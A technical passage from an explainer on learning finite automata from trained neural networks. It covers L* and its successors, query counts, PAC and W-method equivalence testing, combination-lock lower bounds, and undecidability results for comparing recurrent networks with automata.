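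The table already contained the answers for four of the new column's nine cells (b, ab, bb and bbb). Filling the other five takes one query each, so the whole run uses 3 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

Rows with different patterns always belong to different classes, because at least one column is a continuation that separates them. A hypothesis therefore never has more states than the minimal DFA. Each counterexample forces at least one new state, so if the minimal DFA has n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries. The third pattern in the table also proves that no DFA with fewer than three states can match the network, even if no one can answer an equivalence query. With Dyck-1, this lower bound would keep rising as long as the analyst kept supplying counterexamples.

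All of this relies on correct answers. If a wrapper with some randomness accepted bab by accident, the rows for ba and bba would differ, the table would be inconsistent again, and b and bb would become separate states. L* never merges states, so the fourth state would remain in every later hypothesis unless the analyst threw out the bad answer.

### How many queries it takes

Angluin's way of handling counterexamples wastes queries on long ones, since every prefix becomes a row. If the minimal DFA has n states, the alphabet has k symbols and the longest counterexample has length m, then up to n − 1 counterexamples can each add m upper rows. Every upper row needs k extensions, and there can be n columns, so the total number of membership queries can be on the order of kmn².

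Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found that only one new row and one new column from a counterexample matter, and that a binary search can locate them. The notes for the University of Oxford's *DFA learning* prove this by tracing the hypothesis along the counterexample. After i symbols, the hypothesis is in a state that has an upper row. The analyst replaces the first i symbols with the word of that row and queries the result. When i = 0, nothing has changed, so the network gives its original answer. The hypothesis was wrong about the counterexample, so when i is the length of the whole word, the network gives the opposite answer. The answer must therefore flip at some i in between.

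Suppose the first hypothesis for (ab)* had met the counterexample ababbbab instead of bb. The hypothesis accepts it and the network rejects it. The search goes as follows:

| i | word for the hypothesis's state | remaining symbols | query | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ | ababbbab | ababbbab | 0 |
| 8 | λ | none | λ | 1 |
| 4 | λ | bbab | bbab | 0 |
| 6 | λ | ab | ab | 1 |
| 5 | a | bab | abab | 1 |

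The answer flips between i = 4 and i = 5. At that step the hypothesis reads b in its start state and moves to the state for a, as if b and a were equivalent. The continuation bab separates them, because the network rejects bbab and accepts abab. So b becomes a new upper row and bab becomes a new column. The final table has 14 cells, compared with 38 under Angluin's rule.

At most n upper rows, nk lower rows and n columns make n(n + nk) cells, and the searches add about n log m queries, with the logarithm to base 2. *Learning to Prove Safety over Parameterised Concurrent Systems (Full Version)* (2017) states the bound in this form, along with at most n equivalence queries. Without the constants, the number of membership queries is

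O(kn² + n log m).

The survey *Model Learning* (2019) gives O(kn² + nm) queries for Rivest and Schapire's kind of table, which corresponds to searching the counterexample one position at a time. With 20 states, two symbols and counterexamples of up to 100 symbols, binary search needs at most about 1,300 queries, compared with about 115,000 under Angluin's original rule. Analysts who look for counterexamples by drawing random words often find long ones, so this reduction matters in practice.

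The Kearns-Vazirani algorithm, published in 1994, replaces the table with a tree. Each branching point holds a continuation, and each leaf holds the word that represents a state. To find the state for a new word, the analyst appends the continuation at the root, queries the result, and follows the branch for the answer, 1 or 0, repeating this at each branching point until reaching a leaf. For (ab)* the root holds λ. Its 1 branch ends at the state λ, and its 0 branch leads to a second branching point with the continuation b, which separates the word a from the word b. The word ab reaches its leaf after one query, whereas a table would also require an answer for abb.

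In a balanced tree with 1,000 leaves, ten queries are enough to place a word. In the worst case the tree is a long chain and placing a word takes nearly a thousand. The tree also starts from a one-state hypothesis, and each counterexample adds a single state, so it tends to need more equivalence queries. The difference is visible even on (ab)*, with a and then bb as counterexamples for the tree and bb alone for the tables:

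| Algorithm | membership queries | equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|
| Angluin's L* | 14 | 2 |
| Rivest-Schapire | 11 | 2 |
| Kearns-Vazirani | 10 | 3 |

For neural networks, the last column probably matters more than the small differences in the first, because each equivalence query requires searching many test words.

Newer algorithms have not improved the overall bound. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, observe that almost all descendants of L* approximate the Nerode classes by refining a guess that is too coarse. Their algorithm, L#, replaces the table with one tree of words that stores all the answers. It records only which words are provably apart, meaning that some continuation has already produced different answers after them. L# has the same bound, O(kn² + n log m), and was competitive with highly optimised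 older algorithms in their experiments.

They also count the symbols in all the queries, a total of O(kmn² + nm log m). For a network, this is often a better measure of computation than the number of queries, because a recurrent network needs one step per symbol and the number of attention weights in a transformer layer grows with the square of the query's length.

The number of queries can only be reduced so far. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) points out that the number of minimal DFAs grows exponentially with their size, so identifying one takes a minimum amount of information. An n-state DFA over k symbols has kn transitions with n possible targets each, and a yes-or-no answer at best halves the candidates. Learning from membership queries alone therefore takes at least on the order of kn log n queries. For the 21-million-state automaton of Manhattan taxi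 routes that Vafa and colleagues used, that is at least hundreds of millions of queries, while n² is more than 400 trillion.

Fica and Otop get around this by giving the algorithm advice in the form of rules that replace one piece of a word with another without changing the answer. For example, a rule might replace two consecutive closings of a connection with one. The algorithm can then infer some answers instead of querying for them, which substantially reduced the number of queries in their experiments. But they warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the target. This is a serious restriction when the target is a trained network. An analyst who knows that no word containing bb belongs to the source language might supply that as advice, and the extraction would then miss any such word that the network accepts by mistake.

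### Why a fixed sample is harder

All these algorithms choose which words to query. The problem is harder for an analyst who has only a fixed list of words and the network's answers to them. For example, the smallest DFA that agrees with the network on the five words in the first closed table (λ, a, b, aa and ab) is the two-state hypothesis, which wrongly accepts bb.

With the answer for bb, no two-state DFA fits the sample, but 12 three-state DFAs fit all six answers. The sample leaves three transitions undetermined: from state a on symbol a (two possible targets), from state b on symbol b (two) and from state b on symbol a (three). An analyst who could make queries would need only four more, for aab, ba, bab and bbb, to leave just one three-state DFA.

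With a fixed sample, the gaps in the table stay unfilled. Each could hold a 0 or a 1, and the choice affects which rows can share a state. Merging two rows also means merging their extensions, which may cause a conflict many symbols later. Finding the smallest DFA that fits an arbitrary sample is NP-hard, a result that the CPS Research Group credits to E. Mark Gold and Angluin. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the size of the sample.

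The difficulty comes from words missing from the sample. When the sample contains every word up to a sufficient length, as in Vahed and Omlin's experiments, merging states is easy even without queries, but such samples soon become too large to collect.

Mayr gives several reasons for learning a DFA from the network rather than directly from its training data. Besides the NP-hardness, recurrent networks such as LSTMs learn faster and generalise better than algorithms that infer automata from examples, and the training data may not be available.

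An analyst who can choose which words to test still needs equivalence queries. Suppose that the network accepts a single secret word of 20 letters over {a, b} and rejects everything else. The minimal DFA has only 22 states, one for each prefix of the secret word and one for failure. With membership queries alone, the analyst may have to try all 1,048,576 words of that length. A perfect equivalence query would reveal the secret word immediately, because that word is the only counterexample to a DFA that rejects everything. For a real network, the analyst has to search for that counterexample with membership queries.

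## Testing a proposed automaton without seeing inside the network

A network processes one word at a time, so it cannot answer an equivalence query, which concerns all words. The analyst has to test the proposed DFA on individual words instead.

No finite set of tests can prove by itself that the DFA and the network agree on every word. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N symbols, a system can match the model for its first N inputs and behave differently from then on. The analyst therefore has to settle for a weaker conclusion or assume something about the network. Random sampling gives a conclusion about most words. The W-method gives an exact conclusion, but only if the network's language needs no more than a known number of states. Model-guided random testing gives neither assurance and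 is mainly useful for finding counterexamples quickly.

The choice of testing method matters because testing often takes more queries than learning. Vaandrager and Melse call testing the main bottleneck in applications of automata learning. *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks* (Zuurmond, 2024) attributes poor results on context-free languages to approximate equivalence queries, though no DFA can exactly match the non-regular ones.

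### Random sampling and the PAC guarantee

The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is to draw random words and run both the network and the DFA on each. The first word on which they disagree is a counterexample, and if there is none, the DFA passes. The analyst has to decide how many words to draw, because passing on too few is weak evidence that the DFA matches the network.

Suppose the DFA is bad, in the sense that it disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of the words from some distribution D. A single random word then fails to expose it with probability less than 1 − ε. For r independent words, the probability that all of them fail is less than

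(1 − ε)^r < e^(−εr).

With ε = 0.05 and r = 74, this is about 2 per cent.

L* usually proposes several hypotheses in one run, and each bad one gets its own chance to pass. If ten bad hypotheses each had a 5 per cent chance, at least one would pass in about 40 per cent of runs. The analyst therefore makes the tests stricter as the run goes on, and allows the i-th test an error probability of only δ/2^i. Setting e^(−εr) to at most δ/2^i and solving for r gives the sample size:

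r = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

The probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Here the sum is δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ, however many tests the run needs. So if L* stops because a DFA passed, that DFA disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of words from D, with confidence 1 − δ. Mayr credits the idea of combining L* with PAC learning to Angluin's original paper, and da Silva and Yovine use the same formula for transformers.

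| ε and δ | words at i = 1 | at i = 5 | at i = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74 | 130 | 338 |
| 0.005 | 1,199 | 1,753 | 3,833 |

These sample sizes are small and do not depend on the size of the network, the DFA or the alphabet. They depend much more on ε than on δ. Dividing ε by ten multiplies the sample size by ten, whereas dividing δ by ten adds only 46 words when ε is 0.05.

The confidence describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated extractions. With δ = 0.05, at most about one run in twenty would end with a DFA that is wrong more often than ε allows. The guarantee doesn't identify the words on which the DFA is wrong, and an ε of 0.05 still permits an error on one word in twenty. Weiss and colleagues point out that random sampling may take a long time to find a counterexample when the network and the DFA are similar. If the network and the DFA disagree on one word in a thousand,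 the first counterexample takes a thousand draws on average.

The words must also be independent draws from D, so the membership queries that L* makes for its own table do not count towards the sample. Da Silva and Yovine faced this problem with bracket languages. They recorded whether the network accepted each unbalanced word that their learner happened to query. A single acceptance proved that the network's language was outside the class of bracket languages they were looking for. But if the network had rejected all of these words, they could not have concluded that it rarely accepts unbalanced ones, because the learner had not drawn the words independently from D.

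Sometimes a run ends without a pass, for example because the DFA has reached a size limit. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, work out what the failed test still shows. If the DFA disagreed with the network on k of the r sampled words, they replace ε by

(rε + ln C(r, k)) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of r, and take the largest value over the sample sizes that the run could have used. With ε = δ = 0.05, one disagreement raises the bound from 5 to about 11 per cent, and five disagreements raise it to about 29 per cent.

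### How the choice of words can make a pass meaningless

The guarantee covers only the distribution D, which the analyst has to choose. There is no uniform distribution over all words, because there are infinitely many of them. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, describes two common ways to sample words instead. A random-word test picks a length from a fixed range and then generates that many random symbols. A random-walk test keeps adding random symbols and stops with a fixed probability after each one.

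Both can miss almost everything that users would send. Suppose a network accepts exactly the valid dates in the form 12-05-2026. Its alphabet is the ten digits and the hyphen. L* first queries the empty word and the 11 single symbols. The network rejects them all, so the first hypothesis has one state and rejects everything.

The analyst tests this DFA on random ten-character strings. About 3.65 million of the roughly 25.9 billion possible strings are valid dates, or one in 7,100. Even with the stricter setting of ε = δ = 0.005, a sample of 1,199 strings has an 84 per cent chance of containing no valid date. When that happens, the DFA passes and L* stops.

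The guarantee still holds in this case, because the DFA is wrong on about 0.014 per cent of random strings, far below the 0.5 per cent that ε allows. But people who fill in a form mostly type valid dates, and the DFA misclassifies every valid date.

*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls the dependence on D a key limitation of the PAC guarantee, because in practice analysts usually have no distribution in mind. An analyst who knows how people use the network can sample from recorded inputs. In the date example, the first valid date in the sample would show that the DFA is wrong. But the guarantee would then cover only inputs like the recorded ones, and an attacker may send very different ones.

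The analyst can test the DFA on both recorded inputs and random strings by drawing each word from one source or the other with equal probability. If the DFA is wrong on at most a fraction ε of this mixture, it is wrong on at most 2ε of either source, since each makes up half of the mixture. Halving ε restores the original bound for both sources but requires about twice as many words.

### The W-method

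M. P. Vasilevskii (1973) and T. S. Chow (1978) independently found a way to determine exactly, with finitely many tests, whether a black box matches a hypothesis automaton. Their W-method builds the tests from the structure of the hypothesis, but it requires an upper bound m on the number of states in the network's minimal DFA.

Suppose the hypothesis has n states, so the network may have up to k = m − n more. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, define the tests with two sets of words:

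- C, the paths, contains a word that leads to each state of the hypothesis, including the empty word λ for the start state.
- W, the endings, contains for every two states of the hypothesis a continuation that one accepts and the other rejects. It also includes λ.

Each test is a path, followed by any middle of at most k + 1 symbols, followed by an ending:

T = C · Σ^(≤k+1) · W.

They also extend the method from DFAs to non-deterministic automata and to weighted automata whose weights are integers.

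The first hypothesis for (ab)* from the run of L* makes a good example. It had two states, reached by λ and a, and it wrongly accepted bb. Since one state accepts and the other rejects, λ alone separates them, so W = {λ}. The tests depend on m:

| Assumed m | longest middle | tests | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 symbol | λ, a, b, aa, ab | all agree |
| 3 | 2 symbols | the same five and ba, bb, aaa, aab, aba, abb | bb and aab disagree |

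With m = 2, the suite consists of exactly the five words that L* had already queried, so the wrong hypothesis passes. The assumption m = 2 was false because the smallest DFA for (ab)* has three states. With m = 3, the assumption is true and the suite exposes the error.

To see why a pass proves equivalence when m is large enough, suppose that the network and the hypothesis agree on every test. The n paths then lead to n different states of the network's minimal DFA, because the endings distinguish them, so at most k states remain. Each time we extend the paths by one more symbol, they reach at least one new state, until none are missing. The paths followed by up to k symbols therefore reach every state. Call this set of words L.

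The remaining symbol in the middle checks the transitions. Take any word u in L and any symbol x. Some word v in L leads the network's DFA to the same state as ux. The suite tests both ux and v with every ending, so a hypothesis that passes gives the same answers after ux as after v. Since the endings separate any two different states of the hypothesis, ux and v lead it to the same state. Every transition in the network's DFA therefore has a matching transition in the hypothesis. Because λ is one of the endings, matching states either both accept or both reject, so the two machines accept the same words.

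The number of tests grows quickly with k. Suppose the hypothesis has ten states, the alphabet has two symbols and m is 20. There are ten paths, 4,095 middles of up to 11 symbols, and at most nine endings, since separating ten states never takes more than nine words. This gives at most 10 × 4,095 × 9 = 368,550 tests. Some of these tests repeat the same word, because the path to one state often runs through another. If the paths are as short as possible, at most about 203,000 different words remain.

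| Symbols in the alphabet | extra states k | middles | tests, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 630 |
| 2 | 5 | 127 | 11,430 |
| 2 | 10 | 4,095 | 368,550 |
| 20 | 2 | 8,421 | 757,890 |

Even the third row requires far fewer words than the 550 billion that would identify a language of up to 20 classes without a hypothesis. But each extra state multiplies the number of middles by roughly the size of the alphabet.

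It is also unclear how an analyst would choose m. Vaandrager and Melse write that there is typically no sensible way to keep it small in a black-box setting, since each additional yes-or-no variable inside a system can double the number of states. Muškardin notes that an implementation of a ten-state specification can have more than ten states, because bugs often add them. The problem is worse with a trained network. If a network has learned (ab)* imperfectly, an equivalent DFA might need hundreds of states or might not exist.

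The network that accepts one secret word of 20 letters illustrates the suite's exponential growth. The hypothesis that rejects everything has one state, so its only path and its only ending are the empty word, and the W-method's suite is every word of up to k + 1 letters. The suite contains the secret word only if k is at least 19, and at k = 19 it already has 2,097,151 words. An analyst who sets m to 22, the true number of states, gets a suite of 8,388,607 words. Moore already knew of such "combination lock" machines in 1956.

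### Random tests that follow the model

Few of the W-method's tests are likely to reveal a difference between the network and the hypothesis, so many analysts keep its three-part structure but choose the parts at random. In Random-W, the version Muškardin describes, each state of the hypothesis gets a fixed number of tests. Each test follows the path to the state, continues with a random middle section and finishes with a randomly chosen ending.

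All three parts of a test can be necessary. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) uses the example of a coffee machine that responds to every input and charges one euro for a coffee and two for an espresso. A learner has proposed a model with two states, for no credit and one euro of credit, so the model ignores a second euro. One test that reveals this starts by inserting a euro to reach the credit state. The middle part inserts another euro and orders a coffee, and the ending orders a second coffee. The real machine serves both coffees, but the model predicts only the first. Without the last order, the model's predictions would have been correct.

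These tests reach parts of the model that uniform sampling almost never visits. Suppose a network accepts a word over {a, b} only if the word begins with a certain ten-letter code and has no three a's in a row after the code. L* has found the code but missed the second condition, so its hypothesis accepts every word that starts with the code. The hypothesis has 12 states: one for each of the ten incomplete prefixes of the code, one for the complete code and one for failure.

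About one in 1,024 random 20-letter words begins with the code. About half of those then contain three a's in a row, so about one random word in 2,000 is a counterexample. A uniform test of 74 such words would miss the error 96 per cent of the time. Random-W with ten tests per state and random middles of ten letters runs 120 tests. In ten of them, the random middle comes right after the code, and each of those has about an even chance of exposing the error. All ten would miss it in fewer than one run in a thousand.

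This advantage depends on the hypothesis having the correct path to the part it gets wrong. The rule about the a's takes effect after a code that L* had already found. If L* had not found the code, the hypothesis would not contain that path, and the tests would be little better than uniform ones. Random-W would also do no better than uniform tests at finding the 20-letter secret word.

Running a random selection of the W-method's tests is faster, but it loses the method's proof because it leaves out most of the suite. Some versions draw the length of each test's middle section from a distribution with no upper limit, so that every test in the suite would eventually come up. Kruger and colleagues note that such methods can guarantee completeness only in the limit, and only with extra bookkeeping, but often find counterexamples faster than the complete suites.

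The PAC guarantee also loses most of its value. An analyst could draw the tests independently and apply the same formula, but ε would measure errors on the words the testing tool generates. Those words change with every hypothesis and may look nothing like the network's real inputs.

The two kinds of random test work well together, though. The analyst can run model-guided tests until they stop turning up counterexamples, then draw a PAC sample from a distribution that matters. Counterexamples from other sources don't affect the union bound, which counts only the hypotheses submitted to the PAC test. This might still not help in the date example, because the one-state hypothesis has no structure for the guided tests to follow. The analyst needs at least one valid date to start from in that case.

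### Smaller test suites and the assumptions behind them

Since 2024, several groups have looked for assumptions that are more realistic than a limit on the number of states, or that need fewer tests. The set of systems that satisfy such an assumption is called a fault domain. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if every system in the domain that passes all the tests is equivalent to the hypothesis.

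The proof above used the number of states only to show that every state of the network's DFA is within k symbols of a known path. Vaandrager and Melse assume this condition directly. The W-method's tests stay the same, but they are complete for some much larger machines. With a ten-state hypothesis, two symbols and k = 10, the suite covers some machines with as many as 11,263 states instead of 20. For a model of the FreeBSD TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 covers some machines with as many as 9,309 states.

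This makes the W-method look considerably better than its original guarantee suggests, but some newer methods that produce smaller suites do not have this property. One of them produces five tests for a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, coin and push. These tests detect any fault in a machine with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse constructed a faulty turnstile with five states, all within one step of a known path, that passes all five tests. The W-method with k = 1 would detect its wrong response to the sequence coin, push, coin, push.

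They leave open how often faulty systems satisfy the new assumption, and the available evidence is indirect. Hübner and colleagues ran experiments on a speed monitor and an airbag controller with deliberately inserted bugs. W-method suites found more faults than conventional random testing, even outside the original fault domain. Programming bugs may well cause behaviour that differs only slightly from correct behaviour, but it is less clear that a trained network's errors do, since nobody wrote its states one by one.

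Another way to save tests is to use fewer symbols in the middle. In the coffee machine example, the model's state never changes when someone orders tea or espresso. With k = 2, the full suite has 112 tests, and leaving these two inputs out of the middle reduces it to 12. Kruger and colleagues propose three rules for choosing the symbols:

- Keep only inputs that change the state somewhere in the hypothesis, other than by sending it to a dead end.
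- Keep only inputs that still have an effect within a few steps of the current state. This suits protocols whose login inputs stop mattering after the login.
- Keep groups of inputs that tend to occur together, such as a username and a password.

Each rule gives a complete suite only if the chosen symbols are enough to reach the system's hidden states, and an analyst with black-box access cannot check this. Kruger and colleagues therefore mix the rules with the full alphabet. Each option has a weight that grows whenever one of its tests finds a counterexample, so successful options get more of the later tests. A fixed share of the choices stays random, so every option can still be chosen.

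They tried the mixture on 23 models of industrial components with 25 to 289 states and 10 to 177 inputs, allowing 100 million input symbols per run. With the mixture, learning succeeded in at least 80 per cent of runs for 12 of the models, compared with three for the usual random tests. The gain was slight on smaller protocol models. So the method seems most useful for large alphabets, which are common in networks that process events or tokens.

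Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, shorten tests by using the fact that many systems never recover from an error. For example, once a connection has closed, every further message produces another error. A test can therefore stop at the first error, because further outputs would add no information. In a toy version of the TLS protocol, which secures web connections, this cuts the total length of seven tests from 18 symbols to 11. If the analyst also knows exactly which sequences lead to errors, a single test of two symbols is enough. The shortened suites are complete for all systems in the original fault domain whose errors are permanent.

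For a Boolean acceptor, a rejection is usually not an error of this kind. For example, a network that has learned (ab)* rejects a and then accepts ab. The method would fit a language such as the legal move sequences in chess, where no later move can repair an illegal one, but only if the network also keeps rejecting a sequence once it has rejected a prefix. Training on legal games does not ensure that. A network might reject a game at its first illegal move and accept it again three moves later, and every shortened test would stop before that point.

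## Behaviour that queries can miss

The tests described so far can fail if the analyst draws the wrong words or too few of them, which better tests would fix. But some networks differ from a simple DFA in a way that no choice of queries can find quickly. The standard example is a network that works like a combination lock.

### The combination lock

An acceptor that accepts only one word w, of length n over {a, b}, has a minimal DFA with n + 2 states, one for each of the n + 1 prefixes of w and one for failure, as with the 20-letter secret word earlier. There are 2^n such acceptors, one for each word of length n. Together with the acceptor that rejects everything, whose DFA has a single state, they make a set of 2^n + 1.

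Querying a word x of length n shows only whether the secret word is x. Querying a word of any other length shows nothing, because all these acceptors reject it. Even if the network has rejected every word of length n but one, it may be either the lock that accepts the last word or the acceptor that rejects everything. Telling that acceptor from all the locks therefore takes 2^n queries, whatever order the analyst chooses. At a thousand queries per second, that is about 17 minutes for 20 letters and 35 years for 40.

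The number of combinations grows faster with a larger alphabet. A lock machine with n states and d input symbols has d^(n−1) combinations, a result Yannakakis (2006) credits to Moore. With the 68 tokens of the chess models, a five-token secret has about 1.45 billion possible values.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, extends the argument to some other kinds of query. She imagines an opponent who answers queries without choosing a secret word in advance. The opponent rejects each word the analyst asks about and crosses it off, so the answers always fit every remaining word. If the analyst proposes the lock for x in an equivalence query, the opponent returns x as the counterexample, which again rules out only x. Finding the secret this way takes 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case. As before, the analyst can avoid this search by proposing the DFA that rejects everything.

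An analyst of a black-box network has only membership queries. *A Note on the Number of Queries Needed to Identify Regular Languages* (Angluin, 1981) shows that no algorithm can identify every DFA from these in polynomial time, even if it knows a limit on the number of states. With such a limit, a finite set of answers is enough to identify the DFA, but that set may have to be exponentially large.

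Equivalence queries alone are not enough either. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) shows that an adversary can answer any proposed DFA of moderate size with a counterexample that rules out only a tiny fraction of the remaining candidates. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager) therefore places L* in a "Goldilocks zone", where membership and equivalence queries together make learning efficient.

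They also work out how far one kind of query can replace the other. Their proof uses a family of machines with n states and k symbols in which the learner must find the targets of (k − 1)⌊n/2⌋ transitions, each with ⌈n/2⌉ possible targets. In the worst case, finding one target takes either ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 ordinary queries or one equivalence query. With 20 states and two symbols, the learner needs 90 ordinary queries or ten equivalence queries. For a lock of 20 letters, one equivalence query replaces about a million ordinary ones.

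Moore proved that no finite number of queries is enough to identify the network's language if the analyst knows no limit on the number of states. Another language can fit all the answers and differ from the network's on a single untried word. If that word has n letters and the network's language is regular, the other language's minimal DFA needs at most n + 1 extra states. Finding such an exception can take an extremely large number of queries, even when it adds few states.

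### A network that follows (ab)* with one exception

If a network accepts every word of (ab)* and also one 20-letter word w outside that language, its minimal DFA has 24 states. Three are the states of the minimal DFA for (ab)*, which handle all words that are not prefixes of w. The other 21 correspond to the prefixes of w, including the empty prefix and w itself. The start state gives the same result as the accepting state among the first three on every continuation except w.

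An analyst running L* gets the three-state DFA for (ab)* after 14 membership queries, as before. The only word that can show the DFA to be wrong is w. If the analyst tests 1,000 random words of 20 letters, the chance that w is among them is

1 − (1 − 2^(−20))^1000 ≈ 0.00095,

or about 0.1 per cent. An even chance takes about 727,000 random words. If the analyst doesn't know the length and draws it evenly from 1 to 20, the chance for 1,000 words falls to about 0.005 per cent.

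A PAC test will probably miss the exception too. With ε = δ = 0.005, the sample for the second hypothesis is 1,337 words, and the DFA passes more than 99.8 per cent of the time. The analyst then correctly concludes that the DFA is wrong on at most 0.5 per cent of 20-letter words, and the real figure is about 0.0001 per cent. To rule out the exception, the analyst would have to set ε below 2^(−20), which requires about seven million random words. Testing all 1,048,576 words of that length once would take fewer queries.

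Angluin's 1988 paper gives a more extreme case, in which a learner has to identify a lock from random words labelled as accepted or rejected. If an accepted word turns up, the learner names it as the secret. Otherwise, it names any word that has not turned up. This procedure meets the PAC standard with a sample that grows only linearly with n. For words of 20 letters and ε = δ = 0.05, a union bound over all the words shows that 675 draws are enough. If the draws are uniform, the learner almost always names the wrong word, but the guarantee still holds because the true secret and the false one are both too rare under the distribution to matter.

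The W-method would find the exception if the analyst set its limit m to 24 states. The hypothesis has three states, so the test words would need middle sections of up to 22 symbols, and the suite would have about 50 million tests, counting repeats.

### Comparing a network with an automaton when the weights are known

Someone who could read the weights might notice that the network treats one word specially, but full access to the weights doesn't make the comparison solvable in general. The results showing this are for recurrent networks and rely on undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

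Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, study networks with one hidden layer, rational weights and unlimited precision. Each hidden number passes through the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. After every symbol, the network gives a probability to each possible next symbol and to the end of the word. The probability of a whole word is the product of the probabilities given to its symbols and to its end.

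Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks give every word the same probability. The proof uses a 1995 construction by Siegelmann and Sontag, in which a recurrent network simulates any program, one step for each symbol it reads, and stores the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values. Chen and colleagues attach this simulation to the output of a network that reads only the letter a. While the program runs, the network gives probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end of the word. If the program stops, the probability of the end rises at that step to e/(e + 1), about 0.73. This network is equivalent to one that always gives 1/2 to each exactly when the program never stops, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also solve the halting problem.

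*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) replaces the trivial network with a one-state probabilistic automaton that always gives 1/2. Equivalence between a network and an automaton is therefore undecidable too, even when the automaton has only one state. No algorithm can compute a distance between the two either, because checking whether the distance is zero would decide equivalence.

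For any program, Chen and colleagues can build a network that gives some word a probability of at least 0.25 if the program stops, and gives every word less than 0.12 if it does not. A wrapper with a cut-off of 0.2 turns this network into a Boolean acceptor that accepts some word exactly when the program stops. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such network, whether it accepts any word at all.

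Marzouk and de la Higuera also prove this, but they list comparing a thresholded network with a DFA as an open question. For these ReLU networks, the one-state DFA that rejects every word seems to settle the question, since a network agrees with that DFA exactly when it accepts no word.

Real networks have limited precision. A recurrent network that stores 100 hidden values in 32 bits each has at most 2^3200 hidden states, so it is a finite automaton, and an algorithm could in principle compare it with a DFA. In practice, there are far too many states for this to be feasible. The undecidability results are therefore best read as ruling out a general method that works from the mathematics of the network alone, not as showing that any particular trained network is impossible to check.

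### What changes when words have a maximum length

A limit on word length makes every comparison decidable, since the analyst could simply try all the words. The question becomes how long it takes:

| Question | assumption about the network | all words | words of bounded length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give the same probabilities as a given automaton? | ReLU | undecidable | EXP-hard |
| Does it give any word a probability above a cut-off? | ReLU, probabilities of all words sum to 1 | decidable | NP-complete |
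| Does it differ from a given automaton by more than c on some word? | probabilities of all words sum to 1 | decidable | NP-hard |

The problem is EXP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm, but this is less alarming than it sounds. The proof by Marzouk and de la Higuera uses a one-letter alphabet, so a single run of m steps checks every word of up to m letters. The problem counts as hard because running time is measured against the number of digits in m, and even a billion has only ten digits. The result is not an obstacle for an analyst who cares about words of up to 100 letters.

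The NP-completeness result, from Chen and colleagues, is more troubling in practice. It applies to words of length at most polynomial in the size of the network. Checking a word takes one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving a system of linear constraints over variables that must be 0 or 1. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find such words efficiently for every network, even with access to the weights.

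To prove the NP-hardness result, Marzouk and de la Higuera start from a logical formula made of clauses, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and ask whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. A word of n bits stands for an assignment to n variables. They build an automaton whose probability for such a word rises with the number of clauses it satisfies, and a network that gives every word of the same length the same probability. The two probabilities differ by more than a certain amount only on a word that satisfies every clause.

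The network in this construction has two hidden neurons and no memory. The difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, so the result extends to LSTMs and GRUs, and even to networks that store each number in two bits. But unlike a DFA, the automaton follows many paths at once, so the proof does not directly apply to comparisons with DFAs.

When the probabilities of all words sum to 1, an analyst can determine whether any word's probability exceeds a cut-off c by querying words in order and adding up their probabilities. Once the total passes 1 − c, the remaining words share less than c between them, so none of them can exceed it. This requires only queries, but the network must return probabilities, so the method does not work for a Boolean acceptor, which only accepts or rejects each word.

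Two results from Chen and colleagues also expose weaknesses in the search. The most probable word has no computable length limit, and no algorithm can decide whether a given network's probabilities sum to 1.

### Which limits come from the black box

The lock is hard to learn because the answers don't reveal the secret word until the analyst queries it, so a faster computer can't work it out from earlier answers. Anyone who has the lock's transition table can read off the secret by following the path from the start state to the accepting state. If the network is itself available as a DFA, it can be compared with the proposed DFA in polynomial time, as Marzouk (2020) notes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*.

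The weights of a recurrent network determine its answer to every word, but it is difficult to work out what all those answers have in common. Publishing the weights would not remove this limit.

The undecidability is also one-sided. If a network and a DFA disagree, an analyst who tries all words in order of length will eventually find a word on which they differ, even with only black-box access. But however long the search runs without finding one, the analyst can't be sure that none exists.

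White-box access therefore helps with a lock only if the analyst can make sense of the weights. That is trivial for a lock laid out as a table, but may be very hard for a trained network. Access is still an advantage, because the analyst can study the weights instead of having to find the one query in a million whose answer reveals the lock.

### Are such locks artificial?

One can object that worst cases built on locks are a poor guide to real networks, because nobody trains a network to accept a single word. For engineered systems, there is good evidence for this objection. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager report that in practical applications the longest continuation needed to separate any two states is often only one or two symbols. They use this in a version of L# that looks a fixed number h of symbols ahead and learns the machine without equivalence queries if continuations of at most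 h symbols separate all the states. In a 20-letter lock, by contrast, separating the start state from the failure state takes a continuation of 20 symbols.

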